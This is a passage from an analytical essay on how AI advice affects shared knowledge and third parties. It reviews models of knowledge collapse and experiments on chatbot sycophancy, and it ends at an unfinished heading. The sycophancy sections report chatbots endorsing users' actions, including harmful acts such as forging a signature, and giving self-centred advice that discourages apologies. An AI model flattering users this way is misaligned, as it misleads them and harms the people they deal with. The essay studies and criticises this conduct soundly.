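Kevin Zollman, one of the three, had earlier argued that researchers can do better by communicating less. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes his model, in which clinicians choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that, unknown to them, works 50.1% of the time. Each prescribes the drug she thinks is better and shares her results with the colleagues she is linked to. If everyone sees all the results, an unlucky run can convince them all to drop the new drug, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If they are linked in a ring, so that each sees only two colleagues' results, someone is more likely to keep trying the new drug. Clinicians in a ring take longer to agree, but they settle on the better drug more often.

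Stubborn initial beliefs have the same effect. But if researchers are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may never agree. Zollman therefore recommends diversity that lasts long enough for a fair test and then gives way to consensus.

He illustrates the danger with stomach ulcers. Scientists had suggested as early as 1875 that bacteria caused them. In 1954 a respected study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the idea for over twenty years. The study had used a stain that shows the bacterium responsible poorly. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren eventually proved the link and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. It was reasonable to trust a large, careful study, but too many people did so at once.

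The model supports a narrower conclusion than this history suggests. Rosenstock and colleagues reran it, varying the better option's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the group size from 4 to 100, and the amount of data per round, with at least 10,000 runs for each setting. Sparse networks helped only when learning was very hard, with few researchers, little data per round and almost no difference between the options. In other settings, they only made learning slower.

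Other models also show benefits from diversity. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, groups whose members switch to any better solution they come across can outperform groups whose members always copy the best available. But Zollman (2025), reviewing the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, concludes that there is no general answer even to whether more connections are good or bad. He cites an experiment in which people in a partly connected network made more accurate estimates than people who could all see one another, although the standard model of averaging opinions predicts that the fully connected group would be among the best.

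The effect of an assistant that spreads findings quickly therefore depends heavily on how difficult the question is. Such an assistant saves lives when one treatment is clearly better, but it could lead people to stop comparing treatments too early when the evidence is thin and the treatments are nearly equal.

### Herding, where choices hide the evidence

In Zollman's network people share their results, but people often see only what others have chosen. This is the case in the information cascades described earlier, where people copy their predecessors and ignore their own hints. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the classic models in 1992. The problem is an *information externality*. Someone who acts on her own hint gives everyone after her new information, but she gains nothing from informing them, so she copies as soon as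 copying is better for her.

The loss can be large even when everyone reasons well. In the earlier example, with hints that are right 70% of the time and nobody overconfident, a long queue of people settles on the right choice only about 75% of the time (the author's calculation). If 101 of them voted on their own hints instead, the majority would almost always be right.

Laboratory experiments largely confirm that groups waste information in this way. According to Zollman, people give their own hints more weight than a perfect reasoner would, which helps those who come after them. They also fail to notice that people late in a cascade are only copying, which makes the problem worse. A cascade can break if someone receives evidence strong enough to outweigh the crowd.

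An assistant trained on what people say and choose may be learning from copies, including copies of its own earlier answers. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model a population whose members repeatedly average one another's beliefs with the output of an AI system, while the system updates on their beliefs:

a(t+1) = ρ·a(t) + (1 − ρ)·m(t)

Here a is the system's output, m is a weighted average of people's current beliefs, and a low ρ means fast updating. When updating is too fast, no choice of weights reliably makes learning better than it would be without AI across the range of societies considered, because the system keeps counting opinions it helped form. Separate systems, each trained on the beliefs of people who know a particular topic, reliably improve learning. Adapting one central model's answers to each user may not count as separation,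 since all the answers would draw on the same training data.

In a related model, Bos and Bosi (*AI Contagion in Social Networks*, 2026) find that errors passing between people and a retrained AI system die out only if checking and forgetting remove them faster than they are amplified. The later section on voters covers how opinions travel between people.

### How good personal advice can use up shared knowledge

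In the models discussed so far, the group loses information that its members already had. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, examine whether people will keep producing new information. In their model, the advice is honest and improves every decision at the time, and users know exactly how accurate it is, but later users can still end up worse off.

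A good decision in the model needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone, while context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns a single case. The two are complements, and the model assumes that specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, just as a doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat a disease she doesn't understand.

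Learning can both benefit the learner and add to general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and also discovers something that would help other programmers. She decides how hard to work based on what the repair is worth to her, and doesn't consider the addition to general knowledge because it mostly benefits others.

The model measures knowledge by its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of a person's error. The precision of what she knows about her own case is

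Y = 1/σ² + λ_I·e + τ

where 1/σ² is what she knew at the start, e is her effort, λ_I is how much she learns per unit of effort, and τ is the precision of the assistant's advice. Let X be the precision of general knowledge, and G the probability that an estimate of a given precision is close enough to be useful. If success requires both estimates to be close enough, she works until

G(X) · λ_I · g(Y) = e^(α−1)

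The left side is what she gains from a little more effort, where g(Y) is the increase in G from a little more precision. The right side is the burden of that extra effort, and α sets how steeply the burden rises. More accurate personal advice increases Y, which reduces g(Y) and therefore her effort, because someone who already knows a lot about her own case gains less by learning more. General knowledge increases G(X), which encourages effort.

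General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases appear and markets change. From one generation of users to the next, it becomes

X_next = 1 / [1/(X + λ_G·I·e) + Σ²]

where I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ_G is how much each unit of effort adds to the pool, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. If people stop adding to the stock, it runs down.

The following table gives the long-run outcomes in the author's own example, with α = 2, λ_I = 1, λ_G·I = 10, σ² = 2 and Σ² = 0.25. Welfare is the chance of getting both estimates right, minus the cost of effort.

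| Precision of advice | Effort (no advice = 100) | General estimate right | Specific estimate right | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 86% | 62% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 42 | 80% | 80% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 19 | 73% | 89% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 9 | 65% | 94% | 0.61 |
| 6 | 1 | 42% | 99% | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 21% | 99.9% | 0.21 |

Some advice is much better than none, but beyond a precision of about 2, making it more precise does more harm than good. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare rises to a single peak and then falls as precision increases (a *non-monotone* relationship), provided people already know a certain minimum about their own cases.

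The harm appears only in later generations. If advice with a precision of 6 suddenly becomes available, the first generation still has the old stock of general knowledge, and its welfare jumps from 0.50 to 0.85. In this example, the first ten generations are better off than they would have been without the advice, and every later one is worse off. These later generations are the third parties, who would have learned from work that earlier users no longer needed to do.

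### The collapse threshold

In the example, knowledge declines smoothly as advice improves. Knowledge can also collapse suddenly if the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), is above 4. This elasticity is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When general knowledge X is close to zero, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to X², while people supply effort proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, the effort people supply falls faster than the effort required as X falls, so a small stock of knowledge shrinks to nothing.

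A society with such elastic effort can have two futures, depending on how much general knowledge it starts with. Above a certain threshold, people learn enough to sustain that knowledge, but below it each decline causes a further one until none is left. More precise advice raises the threshold, and beyond a critical precision general knowledge falls to zero however much there was at the start.

At an elasticity of 4, which is very high, a 10% cut in the reward for learning reduces effort by about a third. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object that nobody has measured this number, although the collapse depends on it. They expect it to vary between fields, since licensing, liability and professional pride keep doctors and engineers learning even when a machine answers well. That is a good objection to predictions of sudden collapse. But they also suggest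 that with low elasticity the best precision is at or near the highest that technology allows. In the original model, however, welfare eventually falls towards zero even when ε is below 4, as in the table, where ε is 1.

### The proposal to blur advice

Since welfare peaks at a moderate precision, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could make personal advice less accurate on purpose. Adding random noise of precision κ to advice of precision τ leaves an effective precision of

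1 / (1/τ + 1/κ)

In the example, adding noise with a precision of 3 would lower the advice's precision from 6 to 2. If general knowledge has already fallen below the safe level, the regulator first suppresses the advice completely until people have rebuilt that knowledge, then permits it up to the best long-run precision. The MIT Stone Center, which circulated the paper, describes this as a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent cap.

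This reverses the problem in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, where an assistant serving only its user would tell her something a little too optimistic. Here, such an assistant would tell her the truth as accurately as it could, and concern for other people is a reason to hold some of it back. Making the advice less precise need not deceive anyone, because users in the model know how noisy it is.

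It would still give a patient worse advice than her doctor could have had. This harm has almost no weight in the model, which ranks policies by their average welfare over an infinite future, so the losses of everyone who lives through the moratorium count for nothing. A regulator who gave today's patients any real weight would blur less.

Kallel and El Louadi also point out practical obstacles: no company wants to degrade its own product, accuracy has many dimensions and is hard to specify, and countries would struggle to check one another's compliance. They think limits within particular professions are more realistic, since some professions already regulate how practitioners give advice.

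Improving how people pool knowledge avoids the conflict between present and future users. In the model, increasing I always improves long-run welfare, because more people then learn from each person's effort. But the precision of advice that society can safely tolerate grows only with the logarithm of I, so even a huge improvement in sharing allows only a modest improvement in advice.

### Whether AI adds to the stock itself

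AI now contributes general knowledge, although the basic model assumes it contributes none. Kallel and El Louadi cite systems in mathematics and weather prediction, as well as AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures biologists everywhere can use. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI can make discoveries where a computer can check the answer, as in games, algorithm design and formal proofs, but they defend their assumption for fields where checking is slow or expensive.

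An extension of the model includes *synthetic data*, meaning information that AI generates without human effort. This data adds a fixed amount of precision, τ_syn, to the stock of general knowledge in every period. General knowledge then never falls to zero, though more precise personal advice still reduces it.

How much this matters depends on the size of τ_syn, and in the example even a small value has a large effect. If the advice has a precision of 6, long-run welfare would return to its no-advice level of 0.50 if AI added to general knowledge each period just 1% of what people added before there was any advice. At about 8%, welfare would exceed the best result that a cap could achieve without synthetic data. Other parameters would give other percentages, but the pessimistic conclusion clearly holds only if AI's own contribution is very small.

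The extension also treats τ_syn and τ as separate quantities, so it models the case where advice improves and discovery doesn't. In reality, the same advances may improve both. Acemoglu and colleagues link the two in another extension, in which better AI also helps people pool what they learn. General knowledge still vanishes in the long run unless pooling improves fast enough. With α = 2, pooling would have to grow by roughly 65% for each added unit of precision.

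AI may also make it easier for people to share what they discover. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of an assistant that helps a clinician turn a difficult case into a publishable report. Each hour of human effort would then add more to general knowledge, which could make up for people putting in fewer hours.

### Other doubts, and the evidence so far

The assumption that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge seems right for a surgeon but wrong for many patients, who can take the right pill without knowing why it works. If advice kept some value on its own, welfare would not fall to zero when general knowledge did, though people would still lose the benefits that depend on understanding.

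The model also assumes that each generation makes one decision about effort and is then replaced. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that adding overlapping generations and differences in what people want would change the model's conclusions about stability. This is plausible because older people who keep learning and teaching whatever the reward would add a steady flow of knowledge, much as synthetic data does.

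The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report a study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on topics that ChatGPT covers well. These studies fit the first half of the model, in which private answers replace public ones, but they measure public contributions rather than how much people know, so they do not show that general knowledge shrank.

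People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi say the mechanism would fail if this were common. They propose comparing teams that receive assistants at different times, and measuring public contributions rather than productivity. They also suggest testing whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. That would test their own version of the theory, since in the original equations the precision of the advice never falls.

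Such studies would also have to find out where the missing discussions have gone. Programmers who no longer post their questions may still work through them in private chats and company wikis. In that case the knowledge still exists, but other programmers can't look it up, and the companies that run the assistants now hold part of it.

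## Experiments on personal conflicts and choices that affect others

The models described so far assume that people treat others differently once an assistant changes what they believe. Three research programmes have tested this on adults in the United States, two with personal troubles and one mainly with small sums of money. Their results look contradictory, largely because each compares a sycophantic assistant with a different baseline.

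### How often chatbots take the user's side

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often eleven models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They used 11,587 prompts. About 3,000 were general requests for advice that people had also answered. Another 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask readers to judge them. In all of these posts, readers had found the writer at fault. The remaining prompts described harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

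The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, averaged over the three sets. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The models sided with the writers of the forum posts in 51% of cases, where the forum's own rate was zero, and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. (In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues gave the overall figure as 50%.)

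The zero follows from how the researchers chose the posts. The other two rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action, and most replies did neither. For the median model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts took a side. Explicit endorsements therefore made up roughly a tenth of all replies to those prompts (the author's calculation). That share probably understates how often a user would have felt encouraged, since a user can take help without comment as approval.

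### Told they were right, or told they were wrong

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from forum posts where readers had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. They then saw a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Everyone then rated how right they thought they had been, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

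The table gives the average rating after an affirming reply minus the average after a disapproving one, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

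The second experiment is new in the published version. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI system trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it swayed them just as much. A warm tone made no difference to their judgments either. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they already had firm views.

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply from the AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an affirming one. This analysis was exploratory, but writing a letter is closer to real conduct than giving a rating. The difference probably arose partly because the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective.

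Someone who is owed an apology loses out if it never comes. In the imagined quarrels, the forum's verdict suggests that the other person was owed one. Nobody had judged the recalled quarrels, and Cheng and colleagues say in the preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, so some of those participants may well have been in the right. A woman who always apologises to a bullying partner might benefit from hearing that she did nothing wrong, and he would lose only an apology she didn't owe him.

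A bigger problem with the comparison is that every participant received either approval or disapproval, so the experiments don't show what people would have thought if they had consulted nobody. The one-point gap in the live chats could mean that the affirming chatbot made people surer of themselves, or equally that it changed nothing and the disapproving one made them less sure. In the first case, sycophantic assistants harm the people their users quarrel with, while in the second they fail to help those people as a franker assistant could have. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

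### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral assistant in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They had GPT-4o answer without any instruction to take a side, then used a second pass to remove validating language. Two of the researchers, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, had also worked on the *Science* study.

In the longest of the five studies, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it over three weeks. The conversations covered situations where uncritical approval could do some damage, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

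People with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had registered this outcome in advance as exploratory. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt about as well understood by them. But the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the assistant by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group that gap was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the smaller gap accounts for 41% of the effect on satisfaction, but such estimates can't establish cause because the gap wasn't assigned at random.

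The third parties here are friends and relatives. If a user enjoys their company slightly less but sees them just as often, the harm to them is probably small. They may lose more if the user stops confiding in them. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with the sycophantic assistant made participants expect to work a little harder to be understood by someone they would normally turn to. It also made them feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. These effects could weaken a friendship, though they could also spare a friend who has heard about the same problem many times.

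The neutral assistant may have raised satisfaction, rather than the sycophantic one lowering it. The group with no assistant provides no baseline for checking this, because its members completed only the first and last surveys, and the satisfaction question was in the surveys in between.

It is also doubtful that the sycophantic assistant was good for its own users. They felt better after each conversation than the other groups did and found the conversations more helpful. But their emotional well-being was no better than that of people with the neutral or challenging assistant, and they enjoyed other people's company less. Constant affirmation was probably not best for them, so an assistant designed only to benefit its user might also have avoided it.

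### Whether affirmation makes people blame each other

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people enjoyed their friends less because the assistant had turned them against those friends. Another 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Compared with the neutral assistant, the sycophantic one did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

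This weakens the case that affirmation alone turns people against the other person in a conflict. But it isn't a direct replication of the *Science* experiments, which measured how much people felt they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. A man may, for example, blame his sister no more than before and still decide not to call her. And if people take neutral replies as tacit approval, the neutral group also received mild affirmation, which would make any effect harder to detect.

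In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic assistant were more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. This also suggests that the disapproving replies may have caused a good part of the gap in the *Science* experiments.

Someone who follows selfish advice can also hurt a friend without blaming that friend for anything. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed the assistants' advice and found that the sycophantic assistant's was less considerate of others and more focused on the user. That assistant's users also reported stronger intentions to follow its advice.

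### Choices that pay other people

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared using chatbots with using none. They object that the *Science* study compares a sycophantic assistant with an anti-sycophantic one, so it can't show how talking to AI changes what people would have done alone.

The researchers gave 1,510 people ten tasks each, drawn from a set of thirty that other economists had assembled. Participants read about each task and said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first spent up to four minutes talking to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Some chatbots had an ordinary prompt, and others had an extra instruction to help the person feel confident in the way they were leaning. The researchers carried out one of each participant's decisions.

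The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. To see whether this made people's choices diverge, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of people leaning "up", for instance towards sending a stranger more money, with those of people leaning "down". Across all the tasks, the ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's average by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the second group's by 0.103, so the gap between them shrank by 0.216. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

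Contrary to this result, 82% of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

Five of the tasks directly affect what other participants earn.

| Task | The participant's choice | What it does to others |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | How much of $3 to send to a stranger | Each dollar sent gives the stranger $1.80 on average |
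| Public goods | How much of $3 to put into a fund shared by three people | Each dollar costs the giver 60 cents and gives the other two 40 cents each |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect | Cooperating gives the partner $3 or $6 more, depending on the partner's own choice |
| Disclosure | Whether an adviser reveals that an investment scores only 5 out of 20 | The customer loses 15 cents for each point of error, while the adviser earns 15 cents for each point the customer guesses |
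| Redistribution | How much of a contest winner's $3 to give to the loser | One stranger gains what another loses |

The ordinary chatbot did not significantly widen the gap in any of these five tasks. Among all thirty tasks, the only sign of widening was in the price people would pay for two bags of coffee. But only about 500 people faced each task, split between three conditions, so results for groups of tasks are more reliable than results for single tasks.

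Conlon and Schwardmann class eight tasks as moral: the five above, plus questions about a carbon offset, spending on a disease, and a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. They class public goods, the prisoner's dilemma, disclosure and a number-guessing game as strategic. The next table shows how far each chatbot moved people compared with no chatbot, in standard deviations. In the five tasks above, "up" means sending, contributing, cooperating, revealing or giving the loser more.

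| Tasks and chatbot | People leaning up | People leaning down |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, ordinary | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| Moral, more sycophantic | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Strategic, ordinary | +0.01 | +0.13 |
| Strategic, more sycophantic | +0.08 | +0.17 |

Every estimate is positive, though only the 0.14 and the 0.17 are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. People leaning down on the strategic tasks moved significantly up after talking to the chatbot instructed to build up their confidence. If sycophancy made selfish people more selfish, the right-hand column should contain negative numbers, at least for that chatbot.

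These averages are only a rough measure of generosity. "Up" has nothing to do with generosity in the guessing game, and the carbon-offset question had confusing labels. In the prisoner's dilemma and the disclosure game, which offer only two options, the estimates use how sure people were that "up" was the better choice, so they don't show that more people cooperated or told the truth.

### Why convergence doesn't tell us how others fared

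A stranger in the dictator game wants people to send more on average and has no reason to care whether they send similar amounts. Suppose half the participants lean towards giving and half towards keeping the money. If a chatbot persuades the generous half to send 20 cents less and the other half to send 20 cents more, the gap between them shrinks by 40 cents, but strangers receive the same on average. If most participants had leaned towards giving, the same shifts would leave strangers with less on average.

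In general, if a share q of people lean up, and the chatbot moves them by β₁ and everyone else by β₂, then

change in the gap = β₁ − β₂

change in the average = q·β₁ + (1 − q)·β₂

Across all thirty tasks, the two groups moved by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions, so with an even split the average would have barely changed. On the moral tasks, the gap shrank by only 0.07, which is not statistically significant. But with an even split, the average would have risen by 0.06 with the ordinary chatbot and by 0.10 with the more sycophantic one (the author's calculations). This is better evidence than the headline result that the chatbots did other people no harm, although it is weak evidence.

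In the redistribution task, even the average can't show whether a larger transfer is an improvement, because that depends on one's view of fairness. Any money given to the loser comes from the winner, who had a 75% chance of having won on performance and a 25% chance of having won by coin toss.

Two conversations about the public goods task show how an assistant could push someone either way. Both participants were leaning towards contributing little. One asked the ordinary chatbot what it would do. The chatbot said that giving nothing would earn the most, but that it would probably contribute a moderate amount, and the participant contributed $1.61. The other told the more sycophantic chatbot that they usually tried to split things fairly, but that people had let them down. The chatbot encouraged them to trust their experience and protect their own interests, and they contributed nothing.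 Critics of sycophancy fear conversations like the second, but on average people didn't respond that way.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Conlon and Schwardmann's results agree with the *Science* study when they use a similar comparison. Their more sycophantic chatbot left the gap 0.18 standard deviations wider than the ordinary one. Without a group that had no chatbot, they could have reported that sycophancy drives people apart. Comparison with that group suggests instead that talking to a chatbot brings people together and that strong sycophancy cancels the effect.

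The two studies also measured different things. The *Science* study mostly measured how right people felt and what they said they were willing to do. Conlon and Schwardmann measured confidence as well as choices. Their more sycophantic chatbot made people surer of their initial leaning than they were with no chatbot. The gap in confidence widened by about 0.12 standard deviations, but the gap in choices did not widen. Sycophancy may therefore change people's convictions more easily than their actions. That would be reassuring for a single payment to a stranger, but less so for a quarrel between flatmates, where extra conviction could affect their behaviour over months.

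Money may also matter, because participants lose any dollar they send but lose nothing by saying they are willing to apologise. It is hard to know how this affects the results, since people may overstate their good intentions on a questionnaire but may also be more generous with a $3 windfall than with an apology that hurts their pride.

I think the most important difference is that the assistant has only one side's account of a quarrel, while in a game it can work out the payoffs and point out reasons the user has missed. On the tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

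Conlon and Schwardmann offer a model that helps to show why this matters. Two users start with different estimates, separated by a gap Δμ. An assistant has its own evidence about the truth, but it shifts its message towards each user's leaning by an amount β. The users know that it flatters them, so each subtracts the amount of flattery they expect, β̄, and gives what is left a weight w. The gap between their estimates then changes by

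w · [2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

If the assistant flatters both users exactly as much as they expect, the gap shrinks by w·Δμ, because both move towards the same evidence. The gap widens only if the unexpected flattery is more than half the original gap. For example, if the gap is 1 and w is 0.4, unexpected flattery of 0.25 still shrinks the gap by 0.2, but 0.75 widens it by 0.2.

Some evidence suggests that people discount flattery. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for those who used it less often. But regular users may also be better at getting useful information from a chatbot.

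The model assumes that the assistant's evidence is independent of what the user tells it. This is roughly true of the payoffs in a game, but not of a quarrel, where the assistant has only the user's account of events. A careful user would therefore give its verdict on the facts very little weight, while one who mistook it for an impartial judge would count her own story twice. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this mistake. Their participants often described the affirming chatbots as objective or fair, and the chatbots' approval had a stronger effect on people who saw them as more objective.

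Both results may hold in their own settings. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identities are involved, and cite the *Science* study as suggestive evidence. To settle the question, someone would have to repeat the live-chat experiment with people in real quarrels, including a control group that talks to no one.

### How much agreement users want

Cheng and colleagues found that people rated affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones and were about 13% more willing to return for advice. If users always preferred more sycophantic assistants, developers would have a reason to keep making assistants worse for everyone else. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem.

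Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their assistants, without labels, on a personal problem. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

But Conlon and Schwardmann found slightly less demand for their more sycophantic chatbot than for the ordinary one. People rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could easily be chance. Using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o had a larger effect, raising the share who wanted the same chatbot again by more than five percentage points.

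These findings are consistent if people like a moderate amount of agreement. They prefer an assistant that affirms them to one that is neutral or critical, but they don't want one that affirms them more than the usual products do. This resembles Caplan's satiation point, beyond which a pleasant belief brings no further pleasure. The kind of problem may also matter, since someone upset about a friend probably wants more sympathy than someone dividing a budget between milk and juice.

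Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their tasks to dozens of other models. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. This suggests that competition isn't steadily making assistants more flattering. But competition also gives developers little reason to make them less flattering.

### What happened to the other person

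None of the three programmes reports how the other person in a conflict felt or what happened to them. Cheng and colleagues counted apologies in letters but did not measure whether the apologies helped. Ibrahim and colleagues asked users about their friends and relatives but did not question the friends and relatives themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann come closest, because their participants' choices determined what real people earned, but they analysed how much those choices changed.

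Researchers could measure the effect directly by recruiting both people in a quarrel, giving an assistant to one of them at random, and asking the other about the quarrel a month later. The games would need less work because their payoffs are known. Researchers could use the existing choices to calculate how much more or less each recipient, partner or customer earned when the person deciding had talked to a chatbot.

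None of the chatbots in these experiments tailored beliefs for the user's own good. A chatbot that did might recommend an apology to a user who would rather keep her friend than win the argument. Its effects would therefore probably be more like those of the disapproving replies in the *Science* study than those of the affirming ones.

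## Experiments on bargaining and business counterparts

If a firm owner and her supplier cannot agree about an unpaid invoice, they may end up in court, where both pay lawyers, sometimes large sums. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer begin *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) with a study of asbestos lawsuits, in which only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent reached the plaintiffs.

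In the early 1990s, researchers began testing whether people fail to settle partly because each side sincerely believes it is in the right. These experiments did not involve AI assistants, but they show how feeling in the right can harm the other side. People who talk to an affirming assistant feel more in the right than people who talk to a disapproving one.

### How taking a side changes what people expect

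In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. The negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome were biased towards their own interests.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes a 1993 experiment in which Loewenstein and others used a real lawsuit. A motorcyclist in Texas had been hit by a car and sued the driver for $100,000. The researchers gave 160 students the same case file and randomly assigned each of them to play the motorcyclist or the driver. The students guessed what a judge had awarded, said what settlement would be fair, and then negotiated in pairs. The motorcyclists' guesses were $14,527 higher on average than the drivers', and their idea of a fair settlement was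 $17,709 higher. Both differences were large compared with the actual award of $30,560. Each side also remembered more of the arguments that favoured it. The further apart two students' assessments were, the longer they took to settle and the more often they failed to.

That pattern doesn't prove that biased beliefs cause failed settlements, because stubborn people might both expect more and concede less. In the 1995 experiment, some participants therefore learned their role before reading the file, while others learned it only after reading the file and making their guesses (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often.

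Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. They consider the replication successful, but their Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. So the evidence that biased beliefs cause failed settlements is weaker than it first seemed.

The bias is easier to reproduce. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 law students take part in a mock Supreme Court argument. Over half of those who drew the government's side predicted the government would win, compared with under a fifth of those who drew the other side. In most classes the students had known their roles for only about 40 minutes. Reminding them to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference. Stark and Milyavsky cite another experiment in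 which offering 100 euros for an accurate prediction didn't reduce the bias either.

Experienced lawyers make similar mistakes. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of California civil trials in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants got a worse result at trial than the other side had offered. More experienced lawyers made these errors as often as less experienced ones. Cases that reach trial are the ones where bargaining failed, so these percentages overstate how often people misjudge disputes in general.

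### Asking people for the weaknesses in their own case

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the motorcycle case to 49 pairs of business students. They had both students in about half of the pairs first list the weaknesses in their own case, and found that this remedy worked very well.

| | No list | Both listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
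| Average gap between predicted awards | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The percentages come from nine failures among 26 pairs and one among 23, so the true effect could be much smaller. The instruction also warned students that people overlook the weaknesses in their own case. But the list probably accounts for most of the effect, because just telling people about the bias had not helped in earlier research. People who were told about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

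Differences in predictions may not fully explain the failures. According to Autor, a pair that never settled paid a combined $50,000 in fees. Two people whose predictions were less than $50,000 apart could therefore both expect to gain from settling immediately. Among pairs that failed to settle, the predictions were $41,800 apart on average. Some may have been holding out for a better offer, but others may have rejected a deal as unfair even though they expected it to be better than a verdict.

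Beliefs about fairness also seem harder to correct than predictions. Stark and Milyavsky repeated the listing exercise with 468 law students, who acted as lawyers for one side or the other. The exercise reduced the bias in their predictions, but each side's idea of a fair settlement remained biased. An earlier attempt to use the exercise with practising lawyers in real cases had failed altogether, perhaps because the outcome mattered more to them.

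An assistant could easily ask a firm owner to list the weaknesses in her case before she writes to her supplier. On this evidence, she might then predict a judge's decision more accurately but feel just as strongly that she deserves the money.

### Who gains from overconfidence

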